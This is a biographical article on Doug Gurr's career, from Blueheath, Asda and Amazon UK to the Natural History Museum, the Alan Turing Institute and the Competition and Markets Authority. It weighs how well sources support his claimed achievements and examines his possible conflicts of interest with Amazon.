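# Doug Gurr: career in business, public institutions and regulation

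## From mathematics and the civil service to Amazon UK

Doug Gurr is a British executive who ran Amazon's UK business from 2016 to 2020 and has since worked mainly in public posts. He directs the Natural History Museum in London and chairs the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator that reviews mergers, enforces competition and consumer law, and oversees the largest digital firms. He became the CMA's interim chair on 21 January 2025 (*Doug Gurr*, his official CMA biography) and was confirmed for a five-year term on 27 February 2026 (*Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes). From July 2022 to April 2026 he chaired the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The institute is a charity that gets most of its funding from the government.

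| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1992 | University of Aarhus, Denmark | Teacher of mathematics and computing |
| 1992–1995 | Department of Transport | Civil servant, rising to head of the London Underground policy team |
| 1995–2001 | McKinsey & Company | Consultant, then partner; head of the UK retail practice |
| 2000–August 2006 | Blueheath | Founder and chief executive |
| 2006–March 2011 | Asda | Director of strategy, later executive development director |
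| July 2010–2014 | Science Museum Group | Chair |
| December 2011–2014 | Amazon UK | Second in command, in effect |
| 2014–2016 | Amazon China | President |
| From 2015 | British Heart Foundation | Chair |
| 2016–November 2020 | Amazon UK | Country manager |
| January 2019–November 2020 | National Gallery | Trustee |
| December 2020–present | Natural History Museum | Director |
| July 2022–April 2026 | Alan Turing Institute | Chair |
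| January 2025–February 2026 | Competition and Markets Authority | Interim chair |
| February 2026–present | Competition and Markets Authority | Chair |

He has also sat on several government boards as a non-executive director, a part-time member who advises and oversees but does not run the organisation.

The official biographies give little detail about the first half of Gurr's career. The CMA's biography covers everything before Amazon in five short lines, one of which reads "working for the UK government". The 2019 government notice *Douglas Gurr appointed to the National Gallery Board* lists the same five items in nearly the same words, so it doesn't independently confirm them. An older announcement and the grocery trade press provide much more detail.

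### Mathematics, London Underground and McKinsey

Gurr took two mathematics degrees at Cambridge and then a doctorate at Edinburgh, where the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin supervised him. His thesis, *Semantic Frameworks for Complexity* (1990), belongs to a branch of theory that represents the meaning of each computer program as a mathematical object. This object normally describes what the program computes, but not how much time or memory it uses. Gurr extended the method to include the resources a program needs.

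He did this by treating costs as values that combine when one step of a program follows another, and by tying them to Eugenio Moggi's general theory of computation. But Gurr also showed that the theory was not general enough to cover all the examples he cared about.

After a year of teaching at Aarhus, he joined the civil service. The fullest account of that period is the government announcement of his appointment as chair of the Science Museum's parent body, *Douglas Gurr appointed as Chairman to the Board of the National Museum* (2010). It places him at the Department of Transport from 1992 to 1995, where he rose to head the policy team responsible for London Underground. The Museums Association's *Douglas Gurr appointed director of Natural History Museum* (2020) credits him with "senior roles in the civil service". Neither the 2010 announcement nor the later biographies give his grade,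 so it is unclear whether three years in one department, ending as head of a policy team, fit that description.

Gurr then joined McKinsey, the management consultancy. The 2010 announcement lists him as a partner there from 1995 to 2001 and head of the UK retail practice, with the Science Museum among his clients. He probably did not join as a partner, since *Dr. Doug Gurr*, a biography from the charity Speakers for Schools, describes six years at the firm "ending as partner". In The Grocer's *Q&A with Douglas Gurr, Chief Executive, Blueheath*, Gurr said he had been McKinsey's head of retail for more than five years and had divided the job between several countries, including the UK, France and Germany.

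### Blueheath

Gurr founded Blueheath, an online grocery wholesaler, in April 2000. This overlaps with the McKinsey dates by about a year, possibly because he kept a tie to McKinsey while the company got going. When he left in August 2006, The Grocer described him as stepping down after five years, which would put his start as full-time chief executive in 2001.

A corner shop could buy stock cheaply by driving to a cash-and-carry warehouse, or pay more to have a wholesaler deliver. Gurr wanted Blueheath to deliver at cash-and-carry prices, as he told the petrol retailers' magazine Forecourt Trader when the company was preparing to list its shares. According to a 2006 report by Geoff Igharo and Julian Hunt in The Grocer, shops ordered electronically, and Blueheath used software to predict demand, held very little stock, and got its lorries through a partnership with British Bakeries. With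 few warehouses and no fleet of its own, Blueheath had few fixed costs, and Gurr was betting that the saving would pay for delivery.

According to Igharo and Hunt, Blueheath had raised a further £6.5m of venture capital by September 2000. In July 2004 it raised £18.5m by floating on AIM, the London market for smaller companies. In July 2005 it announced a pre-tax loss of £5.7m on sales of £70.2m. That year it also bought two conventional wholesalers, CTM and AC Ward, a sharp change for a firm that had set out to be "virtual".

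In the year to March 2006, Blueheath's sales rose 89% to £132.3m, and its loss before exceptional costs fell 16% to £4.9m. That reduced the loss from about 8% of sales to less than 4%. But Igharo and Hunt estimated that the existing business had grown by only 8%, which would mean that about £6m of the £62m increase in sales came from customers Blueheath already served or had won itself, and the rest from acquisitions.

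In the same statement, Blueheath said it was closing its Tamworth depot and selling £5m of new shares at a heavy discount, and warned that its auditors might qualify the accounts over doubts that it could continue as a going concern. Charles Stanley, one of only two securities firms that followed the shares, suspended its coverage. Tim Knowles, a supply-chain specialist, attributed the company's difficulty to its small volumes, because grocery margins are so low that delivery at cash-and-carry prices works only with large ones. An unnamed rival thought Blueheath's prices were too low for its costs.

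Gurr rejected this pessimism. He told Igharo and Hunt that integrating the acquisitions had limited how fast the company could grow, but that sales had more than doubled each year on average over five years, which he called "a very good track record". Growth in the earliest years, when a company starts from almost nothing, greatly raises such an average. The Grocer still named him the fifth most powerful man in wholesale that year. He left at the end of August, and Mark Aylwin, a supply-chain director from the convenience-store group Musgrave Budgens Londis, replaced him.

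Blueheath legally bought Booker, the cash-and-carry chain, though short biographies of Gurr usually say Blueheath was "sold to Booker". The Grocer reported that Blueheath would acquire Booker's holding company by issuing 1.34 billion new shares. This was a reverse takeover, in which a small listed company buys a larger private one and the larger one's owners end up in control. Booker had sales of £3.04bn, more than twenty times Blueheath's. Its owners would hold 90% of the enlarged group, which would take Booker's name and chief executive. The Morning Advertiser's *Booker to float with reverse takeover* (2007) put the combined market value at about £350m, which would make the Blueheath shareholders' 10% worth about £35m. Booker gained a stock-market listing and Blueheath's delivery business.

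All this happened in May and June 2007, nine months after Gurr left. The Speakers for Schools biography says he grew the start-up "from nothing to £150m turnover in 5 years" and joined Asda's board "following its sale". The trade press supports neither detail. The last annual sales figure under his management was £132.3m, much of it from acquired businesses, and he was working at Asda before the Booker deal existed.

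### Asda

Gurr joined Asda as director of strategy, The Grocer reported in *Asda snaps up Douglas Gurr to direct strategy*. Asda was then the UK's second-largest supermarket chain and belonged to the American retailer Walmart. He later took charge of logistics as well. When Asda changed its executives' titles to match Walmart's, The Grocer reported that he had become executive development director and would develop new areas of the business but no longer run logistics. By 2010 he was a main board director of Asda Group Limited.

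The new areas were largely online. When Gurr resigned at the end of 2010, Asda's chief executive, Andy Clarke, told Retail Week that Gurr had made Asda.com the second-biggest home shopping service in Britain, launched Asda Direct, built up a sizeable financial services business and brought in-store collection to more than 300 stores. As a farewell tribute from his employer, this is weak evidence of how much Gurr himself did, and Clarke gave no sales or profit figures. A better sign of the job's size is that Clarke split it between two executives, the incoming chief operating officer, Simon King, and the chief finance officer, Judith McKenna.

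Gurr gave up his Asda duties on 4 January 2011 and spent three months helping with Walmart's purchase of Massmart, a South African retailer. Fruitnet, a fresh-produce trade site, gave March 2011 as the date of his final departure. He left Asda only about four and a half years after leaving Blueheath, and Just Food reported at the time that he had joined "over four years ago", so the "5 years on the Board" in his official biographies slightly overstates his tenure.

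### Amazon, 2011 to 2020

The Independent reported in 2011 that Amazon was close to hiring Gurr, probably as UK strategy director, for his experience building up a supermarket's online business (*Former Asda executive set to join Amazon UK*). He started that December.

Gurr spent just under nine years at Amazon, from December 2011 to November 2020. He described his roles there to MPs on 24 February 2026, at a hearing on his CMA appointment (Business and Trade Committee, *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026). Committee member Charlie Maynard called him country manager from 2011 to 2020, an error that also appears in the National Museum Directors' Council's *Doug Gurr*. Gurr corrected him, saying he had been the "de facto No. 2" of the UK business for roughly his first two years. He then ran the Chinese business from 2014 to 2016, and only in 2016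 became UK country manager, Amazon's title for the executive who runs its business in one country.

Gurr's achievements at Amazon are harder to establish than those at Blueheath, which had to publish its losses as a listed company. The CMA biography gives his titles and dates for China and the UK, but no sales, investment or staff numbers. For China, it gives only the title of president and the two years.

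The best lead on Gurr's work in the UK is Amazon's announcement of his appointment in April 2016. The journalist Jade-Ruyu Yan (2026), in *Inside ex-Amazon Exec's Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog*, quotes it as promising "heavy investments in our infrastructure", including a UK data centre region for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power. Yan writes that the growth of AWS in the UK coincided with Gurr's time as country manager, but her article does not show that he directed it. Amazon declined to comment to her about his links with the company. An online profile by Leaders GB credits him with expanding Amazon's UK grocery business, which would fit with his years at Asda, but the profile is a weak source.

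Gurr's own recollections are mostly of joining in front-line work. He told the committee that he had packed bags at the tills during his supermarket career and later delivered parcels. The MPs were more interested in how his employers treated their staff. Antonia Bance described Amazon and Walmart as "two noted anti-union companies" and asked whether he would bring that attitude to the CMA. Gurr said that he would not, that he had worked in more organisations with unions than without, and that his experience of unions had always been good. He did not dispute her description of the two companies or defend their record.

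Gurr became briefly known outside business in July 2018, when the press reported that he had warned the government in a private meeting that a no-deal Brexit could lead to civil unrest "within two weeks". No-deal meant leaving the European Union without an agreement on terms, including those for trade. The warning became public through accounts of the meeting, which leave out any reasoning or qualifications he may have given.

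He left Amazon in November 2020. Yan found no mention of the company on Gurr's LinkedIn profile, although the official biographies all include it.

### Amazon and the competition regulators

Gurr's dealings with competition regulators while at Amazon became important later, when he was in line to lead one. When Maynard asked about Amazon's disputes with the CMA and its predecessor, Gurr said he had met regulators in the UK, China, Europe and the United States, as the head of any large business would. He could recall one specific contact with the CMA, over its review of Amazon's minority investment in the food delivery company Deliveroo. Regulators may worry that even a minority stake gives the buyer influence over a rival, or a reason to compete with it less hard.

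The newspaper City AM had written that Gurr "led Amazon in its tussle with the CMA" over the investment. Maynard quoted this line to him later in the exchange, and Gurr did not contest it. Gurr himself said, more loosely, that the Deliveroo review was "probably" his lived experience of the regulator.

Maynard asked whether he wanted to add anything about Amazon UK's other dealings, and Gurr said that nothing "particularly springs to mind". Maynard then read out a list of investigations, the earliest of which was an Office of Fair Trading investigation in 2012 and 2013 into price parity, the practice of barring sellers from offering their goods more cheaply elsewhere than on Amazon. The Office of Fair Trading was the CMA's predecessor, so Gurr's answer about the CMA was accurate, but the question had also covered the predecessor, and by his own dates he was second in command of the UK business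 at the time. Most of the other items, including a 2022 investigation into Amazon's marketplace for outside sellers and the CMA's work on cloud services, came after he had left and bear more on the company's record than on his.

The fake-reviews inquiry is hard to place in either group, because the MPs disagreed about when it began. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said that the CMA had investigated Amazon over fake reviews in May 2020, during Gurr's last six months as country manager. If so, Gurr might have been expected to mention it. Maynard said the investigation ran from 2021 to 2025, which would mean it opened after Gurr had left for the museum. Gurr did not correct either of them.

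He returned to the subject unprompted later in the hearing, as his example of a problem that needs a regulator. He argued that people fake reviews because shoppers rely on them, and he was sure that many companies had known it. No company wanted to act unless its competitors did the same, and competitors, for good reason, do not talk to one another about such things. The CMA's intervention got round this. Gurr thought it had helped shoppers, small firms and the marketplaces, which did not want fake reviews but "needed that nudge". Byrne had put the cost of fake reviews to the country at up to £300m. If Gurr's explanation is right, it also applies to the marketplace he had been running.

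## Natural History Museum director and government board member

Gurr sat on public and charity boards for more than ten years before he ran a public body. He started at the Science Museum, a former client of his at McKinsey. He was already a trustee of its parent body, the National Museum of Science and Industry, when the Prime Minister appointed him chair from July 2010. The group, later renamed the Science Museum Group, also included the National Railway Museum in York, the National Media Museum in Bradford and Locomotion, a museum in Shildon. According to *Douglas Gurr appointed as Chairman to the Board*, the chair could claim expenses but drew no salary. Gurr chaired the group while working as an executive at Asda and Amazon, and he also held most of his later board posts alongside a full-time job.

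| Body | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Science Museum Group | Trustee, then chair | Chair from July 2010 to 2014 |
| British Heart Foundation | Chair | From 2015 |
| Landmark Trust, a charity that restores historic buildings | Trustee | In post by 2017 |
| HM Land Registry | Non-executive director | June 2018–November 2020 |
| National Gallery | Trustee | January 2019–November 2020 |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Non-executive director | Exact dates unclear |
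| Department of Health and Social Care | Non-executive director | In post in 2021, exact dates unclear |

In June 2020 he was running Amazon UK, chairing the British Heart Foundation and sitting on the boards of the National Gallery, the Landmark Trust and the Land Registry. His role at the health department included "responsibility for the union" of the UK's four nations.

### What a government board member can decide

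The Land Registry, which records who owns land and property in England and Wales, recruited its new directors through open competition. Its advertisement, *Land Registry 3 x Non-Executive Board Members* (2017), offered £20,000 a year for up to ten meetings and listed three specialisms: finance, law, and digital transformation. The registry was planning the largest overhaul in its history, including a trial of a system that would let property change hands almost instantly. It wanted the digital specialist to have led major changes to staff, processes and technology. The notice of Gurr's appointment doesn't match names to seats, but the digital seat is the one that fits his career.

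Directors of this kind have little formal power. Under HM Land Registry's *Framework document 2020* (2020), the business secretary appoints the chair and the independent non-executives, and appoints the chief executive on the advice of the chair and a recruitment panel. According to HM Land Registry's *Caroline Crowther and Charlotte Spencer*, the non-executives are responsible for "constructively challenging" the executives and giving them guidance and support. Board members at the health department advise on strategy, performance and governance, and the health secretary chairs their meetings, according to Healthcare Management's *Former health secretary takes senior DHSC role*.

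So a director like Gurr could question a plan to move records onto rented computers, or press for a faster one, but had no formal say over which supplier won the contract. A Land Registry spokesperson told Yan that its non-executives have never been "able to input into procurement activities and decisions". They could still influence how much computing the organisation decided it needed.

### Running the museum

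The Natural History Museum announced in June 2020 that the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had approved Gurr's appointment as director. He was to succeed Sir Michael Dixon, who had said the year before that he would step down. Lord Green, who chaired the trustees, cited Gurr's academic background, his work with public organisations and his "digital understanding".

Alan Leighton, national secretary of the trade union Prospect, said Gurr's appointment sent an unfortunate message to people who had spent their careers in museums (*Appointing an external candidate to this role at the Natural History Museum*, 2020). With museums closed by the pandemic and short of income, he hoped Gurr would at least argue strongly for rescue funding. In *National institutions should be leading the way on hiring women*, Street-Porter (2020) called the appointment a missed chance to choose a woman, and thought Amazon's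 packaging and deliveries were hard to reconcile with a museum of the natural world.

Leighton had a point because, as the Museums Association noted, Gurr had never worked in a museum. But he had chaired one of the largest museum groups in the country for four years, so he knew how national museums are governed and funded, if not how to curate a collection or lead scientists. He told the Business and Trade Committee that he had good experiences with unions, including the several he dealt with at the museum, though this is only his account.

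He took over a research institute as well as a visitor attraction. In 2020 the museum had more than 80 million specimens and about 300 scientists, and it has since reported having 350 scientists. Its strategy is to create "advocates for the planet", people persuaded by a visit or a piece of research to act for nature. Gurr inherited this strategy, which the announcement of his appointment already described as the museum's mission. In his own statement that day, he praised the museum's vision of a future in which "people and planet thrive".

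Yan quotes the CV Gurr submitted for the CMA post, which lists "raising over £400m" for the museum's scientific and public programmes among his achievements. The CV line does not separate government grants from gifts and sponsorship, or show how much the museum had secured before he arrived. A director can fairly take credit for money that comes in during his tenure, but the figure is a total for the institution and is weak evidence of how much he personally brought in.

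Visitor numbers have probably grown under Gurr. The museum reported more than five million visitors a year when it appointed him. *Two London museums are the most visited in the world* (Lawrence, 2026) gives a combined 2025 figure of more than 13 million for the Natural History Museum and the British Museum. The British Museum would have had to receive about eight million of those visitors for the Natural History Museum's number not to have grown. It is unclear how much of any increase is due to Gurr, because he arrived during a pandemic and visitors would have returned under any director.

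The museum has also been reopening and rebuilding galleries. In September 2026 it reopened a gallery after 80 years, with 50 objects about people's relationship with nature (Hardaker, *First look inside Natural History Museum gallery reopening after 80 years*, 2026). The gallery will stay open for 18 months, and a permanent one is due in 2029. By December the museum had won a £5.8m grant for a children's gallery and was planning to redevelop its western galleries (Museums Association, *Natural History Museum gets £5.8m grant for new children's gallery*, 2026).

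The Urban Nature Project, the only programme named in the line of Gurr's CV that Yan quotes, remade the museum's five-acre gardens in London. It is also the clearest example of data science in the museum's research under him. Sensors in the gardens record environmental conditions, and their readings go into a shared data system for tracking how nature in cities changes. The museum is developing the system with Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The sensors gathered more than 11 million records in their first year, or about 30,000 a day, according to blooloop's *Natural History Museum's 'living laboratory' garden unlocks new biodiversity insights* (2026). The scientific value of these records will depend on what researchers find in them.

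### Amazon and his public posts

AWS also sold computing services to the Land Registry while Gurr sat on the registry's board and ran Amazon UK. The registry awarded AWS a £4.8m contract in February 2020, according to the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2020). Soni's *UK land registry faces heat over cloud contract to AWS* reported suggestions that the award could damage public trust. The registry replied that Gurr had "no involvement in any contract procurement decisions" and no say in AWS's business decisions. It had bought through G-Cloud, a government scheme that lets public bodies buy from a list of suppliers on terms agreed in advance. Buyers under such a scheme may hold a small competition or purchase directly, and the contract notice does not show which the registry did.

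Yan calls this the registry's first contract with AWS, but Contracts Finder (2018) lists a smaller one from March 2018. That was three months before the registry announced Gurr's appointment, though about six months after the final interviews for the board seats. The registry also bought Microsoft's Azure service through a reseller in February 2020 (Contracts Finder, 2020). A year later, it replaced the £4.8m AWS contract with one worth £9m (Contracts Finder, 2021).

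| Awarded | Service | Value | Planned length | Average per year | Gurr on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | AWS | £594,256 | 2 years | £0.3m | No |
| February 2020 | AWS | £4.8m | 4 years | £1.2m | Yes |
| February 2020 | Microsoft Azure | £720,800 | 2 years | £0.4m | Yes |
| February 2021 | AWS | £9m | 3 years | £3m | No |

The planned yearly value of the AWS contracts rose about fourfold with the 2020 award, then another two and a half times in 2021, three months after Gurr left. The registry was already an AWS customer before he joined and was a much bigger one after he left, so it is hard to treat his presence as the cause. A decision during his time to put more of its services in the cloud could explain both increases, and a digital director might well have supported such a decision. But neither Soni nor Yan cites a document or witness connecting him to the choice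 of supplier.

A second dispute arose that August, when the government put Gurr on the panel to choose its chief digital officer. The job paid up to £200,000 a year plus a bonus. The appointee would lead 18,000 digital staff, replace old government IT systems and oversee the Government Digital Service, according to that body's *Digital, data and technology (DDaT) senior leadership changes* (2020). Isabel Doverty, a civil service commissioner, led the search, and the panel also included Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, and Joanna Davinson, the Home Office's digital chief, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon UK boss to help select new government CDO*. Gurr was still Amazon's UK country manager while he helped to pick an official whose decisions could bring AWS a great deal of work.

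AWS already had some of that work. Trendall (2020), in *Amazon hosting deal with GDS doubles to £6.6m*, reported that the Government Digital Service had signed a new one-year hosting contract with AWS from 1 July, at twice the price of the previous year's. Gurr had also contributed to a review of how the government organised its digital staff. Lord True, a Cabinet Office minister, said that several members of the Digital Economy Council had done so. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple also had representatives on the council. Lord True added that the review covered structures and processes and did not consider "particular strategies for government".

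The Civil Service Commission replied that its representatives were on the panel to make sure members declared and dealt with their conflicts of interest. The Cabinet Office called the panel's mix of officials and outside specialists "entirely normal". Trendall understood that the officials who approved Gurr's place had considered his Land Registry seat and his upcoming move to the museum.

The hosting contract began almost eight weeks before the recruitment did, so Gurr's place on the panel cannot explain it. AWS was also winning far larger deals elsewhere in government, including one worth £100m at the Home Office. The better objection is that, in principle, a supplier's UK head should not help to choose a senior customer. Even if he is about to leave and behaves impeccably, the losing candidates and the supplier's rivals cannot check that he did. Declaring the interest makes the other panel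 members aware of the conflict but does not remove it.

At the museum the link with Amazon is more direct. AWS is the lead sponsor of the Urban Nature Project, which Yan describes as the museum's first and only partnership with the company. A museum spokesperson told her that Gurr "was not involved in securing" the partnership. Yan contrasts this with Gurr's CV, where he lists the project among the programmes he raised money for. Both can be true if Gurr found other money for the garden while colleagues dealt with AWS, and the word "lead" implies that there were other sponsors. But Gurr does not exclude the AWS money in his CV. The museum did not tell Yan who made the first approach, which one would need to know to settle the question.

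Yan also reports that Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, became a museum trustee while Gurr was director. The museum replied that the Prime Minister had appointed her, that everyone had followed the proper process and that the appointment was on the public record. The museum has said that prime ministers also appointed two other trustees, Harris Bokhari and the ecologist Yadvinder Malhi. This rebuts the suggestion that Gurr gave a former colleague a seat, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the museum put her name forward. The trustees oversee the director, so her appointment also gave a senior executive of Gurr's former employer, and of a museum sponsor, a role in supervising him.

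Gurr told the Business and Trade Committee that he had sold his Amazon shares when he became the CMA's interim chair, which means he still owned some during his first four years at the museum. A garden sponsorship is far too small to affect Amazon's share price, so he stood to gain nothing noticeable from it. He has been more cautious since, and in March 2026 he stepped aside from a CMA decision on cloud services.

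### Two jobs in one week

Gurr stayed on as museum director when he took over the CMA, and the government has confirmed that he will keep both roles. At the February 2026 hearing Byrne, the committee's chair, told him that the museum felt like "a seven-day-a-week job", especially with the fundraising targets it faced over the next year or two.

Gurr replied that an adviser had once told him to spend a third of his time on sleep, a third on work and a third on everything else, which gives 56 of the week's 168 hours to work. He said he kept careful records of his diary, which showed that he had spent 40 hours a week on the museum and 15 on the CMA over the previous 12 months. He said that for 20 to 25 years he had fitted a full-time job into four or four and a half days and used the rest of the week for a second role, and he cited his posts at the Science Museum Group, the British Heart Foundation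 and the National Gallery. He also said the museum's trustees and the two government departments concerned were comfortable with the arrangement.

Byrne was not persuaded. He said posts like the CMA chair often pay for two days a week but take up twice that, especially in an emergency. When he asked which organisation would come first if both had a crisis at once, Gurr said, "You manage both." He added that he would work extra hours when needed, rely on good teams and stay calm, and that he had worked harder than this during the pandemic.

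His career supports the claim that he can hold several posts at once, but it is weaker evidence that he can combine these two. His earlier second roles were at charities and museums, where a clash with his main job might mean postponing a meeting. The CMA makes decisions worth billions to companies and works to legal deadlines. The figures total 55 hours, one short of his limit, and they leave out his work as chair of the Alan Turing Institute, a post he held throughout those 12 months.

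## Chair of the Alan Turing Institute, 2022 to 2026

Gurr became chair of the Alan Turing Institute on 1 July 2022, according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. He succeeded Howard Covington, who had been chair since 2015, the year five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a government funding body, founded the institute. It is headquartered in the British Library and had about 440 staff by late 2024.

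A charity's trustees are responsible for controlling its work, management and administration. The chair leads them, while a chief executive runs the organisation day to day. When the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a new chair in 2026, it sought someone to lead the board on governance, strategy and accountability, represent the institute to government, funders, defence agencies and universities, and work closely with the chief executive. The board ran the search itself, using a headhunter, whereas Gurr's appointments at the Science Museum and the Natural History Museum had needed the Prime Minister's approval.

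The advertisement lists the work as about 30 days a year, or between four and five hours a week. If Gurr spent that long on it, his work for the institute, the museum and the CMA totalled nearly 60 hours a week in the year before his February 2026 hearing, which was also the institute's most troubled year. He had told MPs that 56 hours was a sensible share of the week.

### New strategy, new chief executive, new money

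In March 2023 the institute published a strategy called "Turing 2.0", which directed its research towards health, the environment and national security. That July it named Jean Innes as its next chief executive. Innes had a doctorate from Cambridge and had trained as a chemist, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Alan Turing Institute appoints Jean Innes as new CEO* (2023). Like Gurr, she had worked at Amazon.

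The government announced £100m for the institute in March 2024, and EPSRC awarded it as core funding over five years. The charity's income in the year to March 2024 was £45m, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). At £20m a year, the grant would equal a little under half of that income.

A review that spring recommended the five years of funding but called the institute's governance "not fit for purpose". Jack reported in *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* that the reviewers also found financial oversight too weak to give assurance about how the institute spent all its public money. Innes replied that the institute had already updated its constitutional documents. Governance is primarily the board's responsibility, so this criticism applies to Gurr more directly than most of the later criticism. In his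 defence, he had been chair for less than two years and had inherited the arrangements.

The institute then cut its research, by its own later account, from more than 100 projects to a focused programme in areas of "distinctive national value". There was a reasonable case for this. An income of £45m divided among 100 projects gives each at most £450,000 a year, before rent and administration, and many university departments could do work on that scale without a national institute.

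The strategy led to the loss of staff and of subjects that no longer fitted it. By September 2025 both directors of the Public Policy Programme had left, and a member of the House of Lords asked the government for its view of the programme's potential closure (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). In reply, the minister Lord Vallance referred to the 2024 review's advice on carrying out the strategy.

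### The staff protests of 2024

Staff protested twice in 2024, and later press reports sometimes treat the two protests as one. The first was about appointments. Carter reported in *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues* that the institute had chosen four directors to lead its work on sustainability, health and national security. They included Marc Deisenroth, a professor of machine learning. The four were apparently the senior academics, all men, whose appointment led about 180 staff to sign a letter questioning the institute's commitment to diversity. The letter became public in March.

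Faragher (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations*, writes that the 180 signatories also declared no confidence in the leadership. In other accounts, that declaration came in the second letter, which fewer people signed.

The second protest followed the start of a redundancy consultation in October 2024, which affected around 140 people, nearly a third of the staff. In December, 93 employees wrote to the board saying they had no confidence in the executive leadership and asking the trustees to intervene. They complained of poor decisions, too little transparency and unclear direction, and described rising stress and burnout. They also warned the cuts were putting the institute's reputation at risk. Politico reported at the time that an internal review had reached similar conclusions.

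The December letter was more serious for Gurr because it asked his board to act against the executives it supervised. Innes did not announce her resignation for another nine months. Trustees who had approved a restructuring would not normally abandon it because staff facing redundancy objected, and 93 people were only about a fifth of the workforce. But if an internal review did reach the same conclusion as the staff, the board had evidence from people with less at stake.

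### Kyle's letter and the complaint to the regulator

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to Gurr demanding new leaders and a further overhaul to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that the UK can build and control for itself. Kyle later became business secretary and put Gurr forward as permanent chair of the CMA.

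Kyle also wrote that the reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government money from 2026–27, and he warned that the government could review the institute's long-term funding in 2026. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* describes this as a threat to pull the funding. The published extracts are milder, but a charity that gets most of its income from the government could hardly treat the reforms as optional. The institute is legally independent, so funding was the minister's main means of influencing it.

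The institute welcomed the letter and said it was "stepping up". It had around 50 more staff at risk of redundancy at the time.

In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They stayed anonymous "due to a well-founded fear of retaliation", according to Capital Business' *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* (2025), a republished BBC report. They made eight points, including that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew the £100m. The Guardian reported that they also accused the trustees of failing in core legal duties, such as giving strategic direction and ensuring accountability, and of not acting on the previous year's letter of no confidence. The complaint went further than the 2024 protests because it was about the board itself.

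Gurr and Innes answered in a letter to staff, which the BBC saw. They acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging". Gurr wrote that the institute would "step up at a time of national need" and had set up a senior working group with government officials. He added that defence should not be the "sole focus", and that some work on health and the environment would continue where it suited the government and private funders.

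The two said they had not seen the complaint, and did not respond directly to the accusations of a toxic culture, "retaliation" and "defensiveness". They affirmed their commitment to "honesty, integrity and transparency" and linked to the institute's whistleblowing guidelines. The whistleblowers called the response "performative" and told the BBC it was "just talk, no action, nothing has changed".

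Some outsiders connected the two disputes. Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not think a defence focus "inherently problematic", but objected to its use as "cover for broader institutional failure" (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*). His objection has some support, because the governance criticisms and both staff letters came before Kyle's demand and a new mission could not have addressed them.

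Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* quotes a statement in which Gurr thanked her for a "major contribution" and listed the £100m, a more focused approach to science and a restructuring due to finish that autumn. Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift* reports that the board wanted her successor to work more closely with defence and security organisations and to bring in more expertise from that field, including on the board. Kyle and the whistleblowers had both asked for new leadership, for rather different reasons, and the institute got a new chief executive while Gurr remained as chair.

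### "No substance"

In an interview published by the BBC on 28 October 2025, Gurr denied that the institute had a toxic culture. He said that an outside party had independently investigated the whistleblowers' claims and found "no substance" in them. He did not name the investigator, and neither the name nor the report seems to have become public.

It is also unclear which complaint he meant. Before the August complaint, someone had sent an anonymous one to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government research funder that EPSRC belongs to. UKRI told Civil Society that it had passed this complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team rather than investigate it, because the institute is a separate legal body. The institute said in August that an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns. If Gurr was referring to the same investigation, it was finished before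 the Charity Commission had decided what to do about the eight points, and the organisation under complaint had arranged it. An outside investigator can still do an honest job in that situation, but readers cannot check who it was, what the questions were or whether staff felt safe answering them.

Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported in September that the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, its ordinary way of looking into concerns about a charity. Such a case is less serious than a statutory inquiry, in which the Commission can compel evidence and suspend trustees. The Commission closed the case in March 2026 without opening an inquiry, and gave the trustees formal regulatory advice and guidance. The Guardian's report of 26 March described this as a warning to the institute about its legal duties.

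Formal advice of this kind sets out trustees' legal duties. The Commission can give it without deciding whether the complainants' account is true. The advice is not a finding of misconduct or mismanagement, but it does not clear the trustees either. The Commission can issue an official warning, which is a separate power, only where it believes that trustees have breached their duties or that there has been misconduct. If trustees ignore the advice, the Commission has a reason to use stronger powers.

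The outcome casts doubt on the claim that the whistleblowers' complaints had "no substance", though it does not prove the whistleblowers right. The Commission could have closed the case without formal advice, but it evidently thought the board needed it. It addressed the advice to all the trustees, whom Gurr led.

MPs did not raise any of this when they questioned him about the CMA job on 24 February 2026, although the Commission's case was still open. Liam Byrne began the hearing with a long list of the committee's concerns that did not include the institute.

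### Departure and successors

The institute announced on 1 April 2026 that Gurr was stepping down because of his permanent appointment at the CMA. The announcement came less than a week after the news of the Commission's advice, but nothing in the public record connects the two events.

UKRI published the results of its own review in the same week. According to its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted the institute to adopt a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, make its governance stronger and more transparent, and reinstate outside scientific advice and scrutiny.

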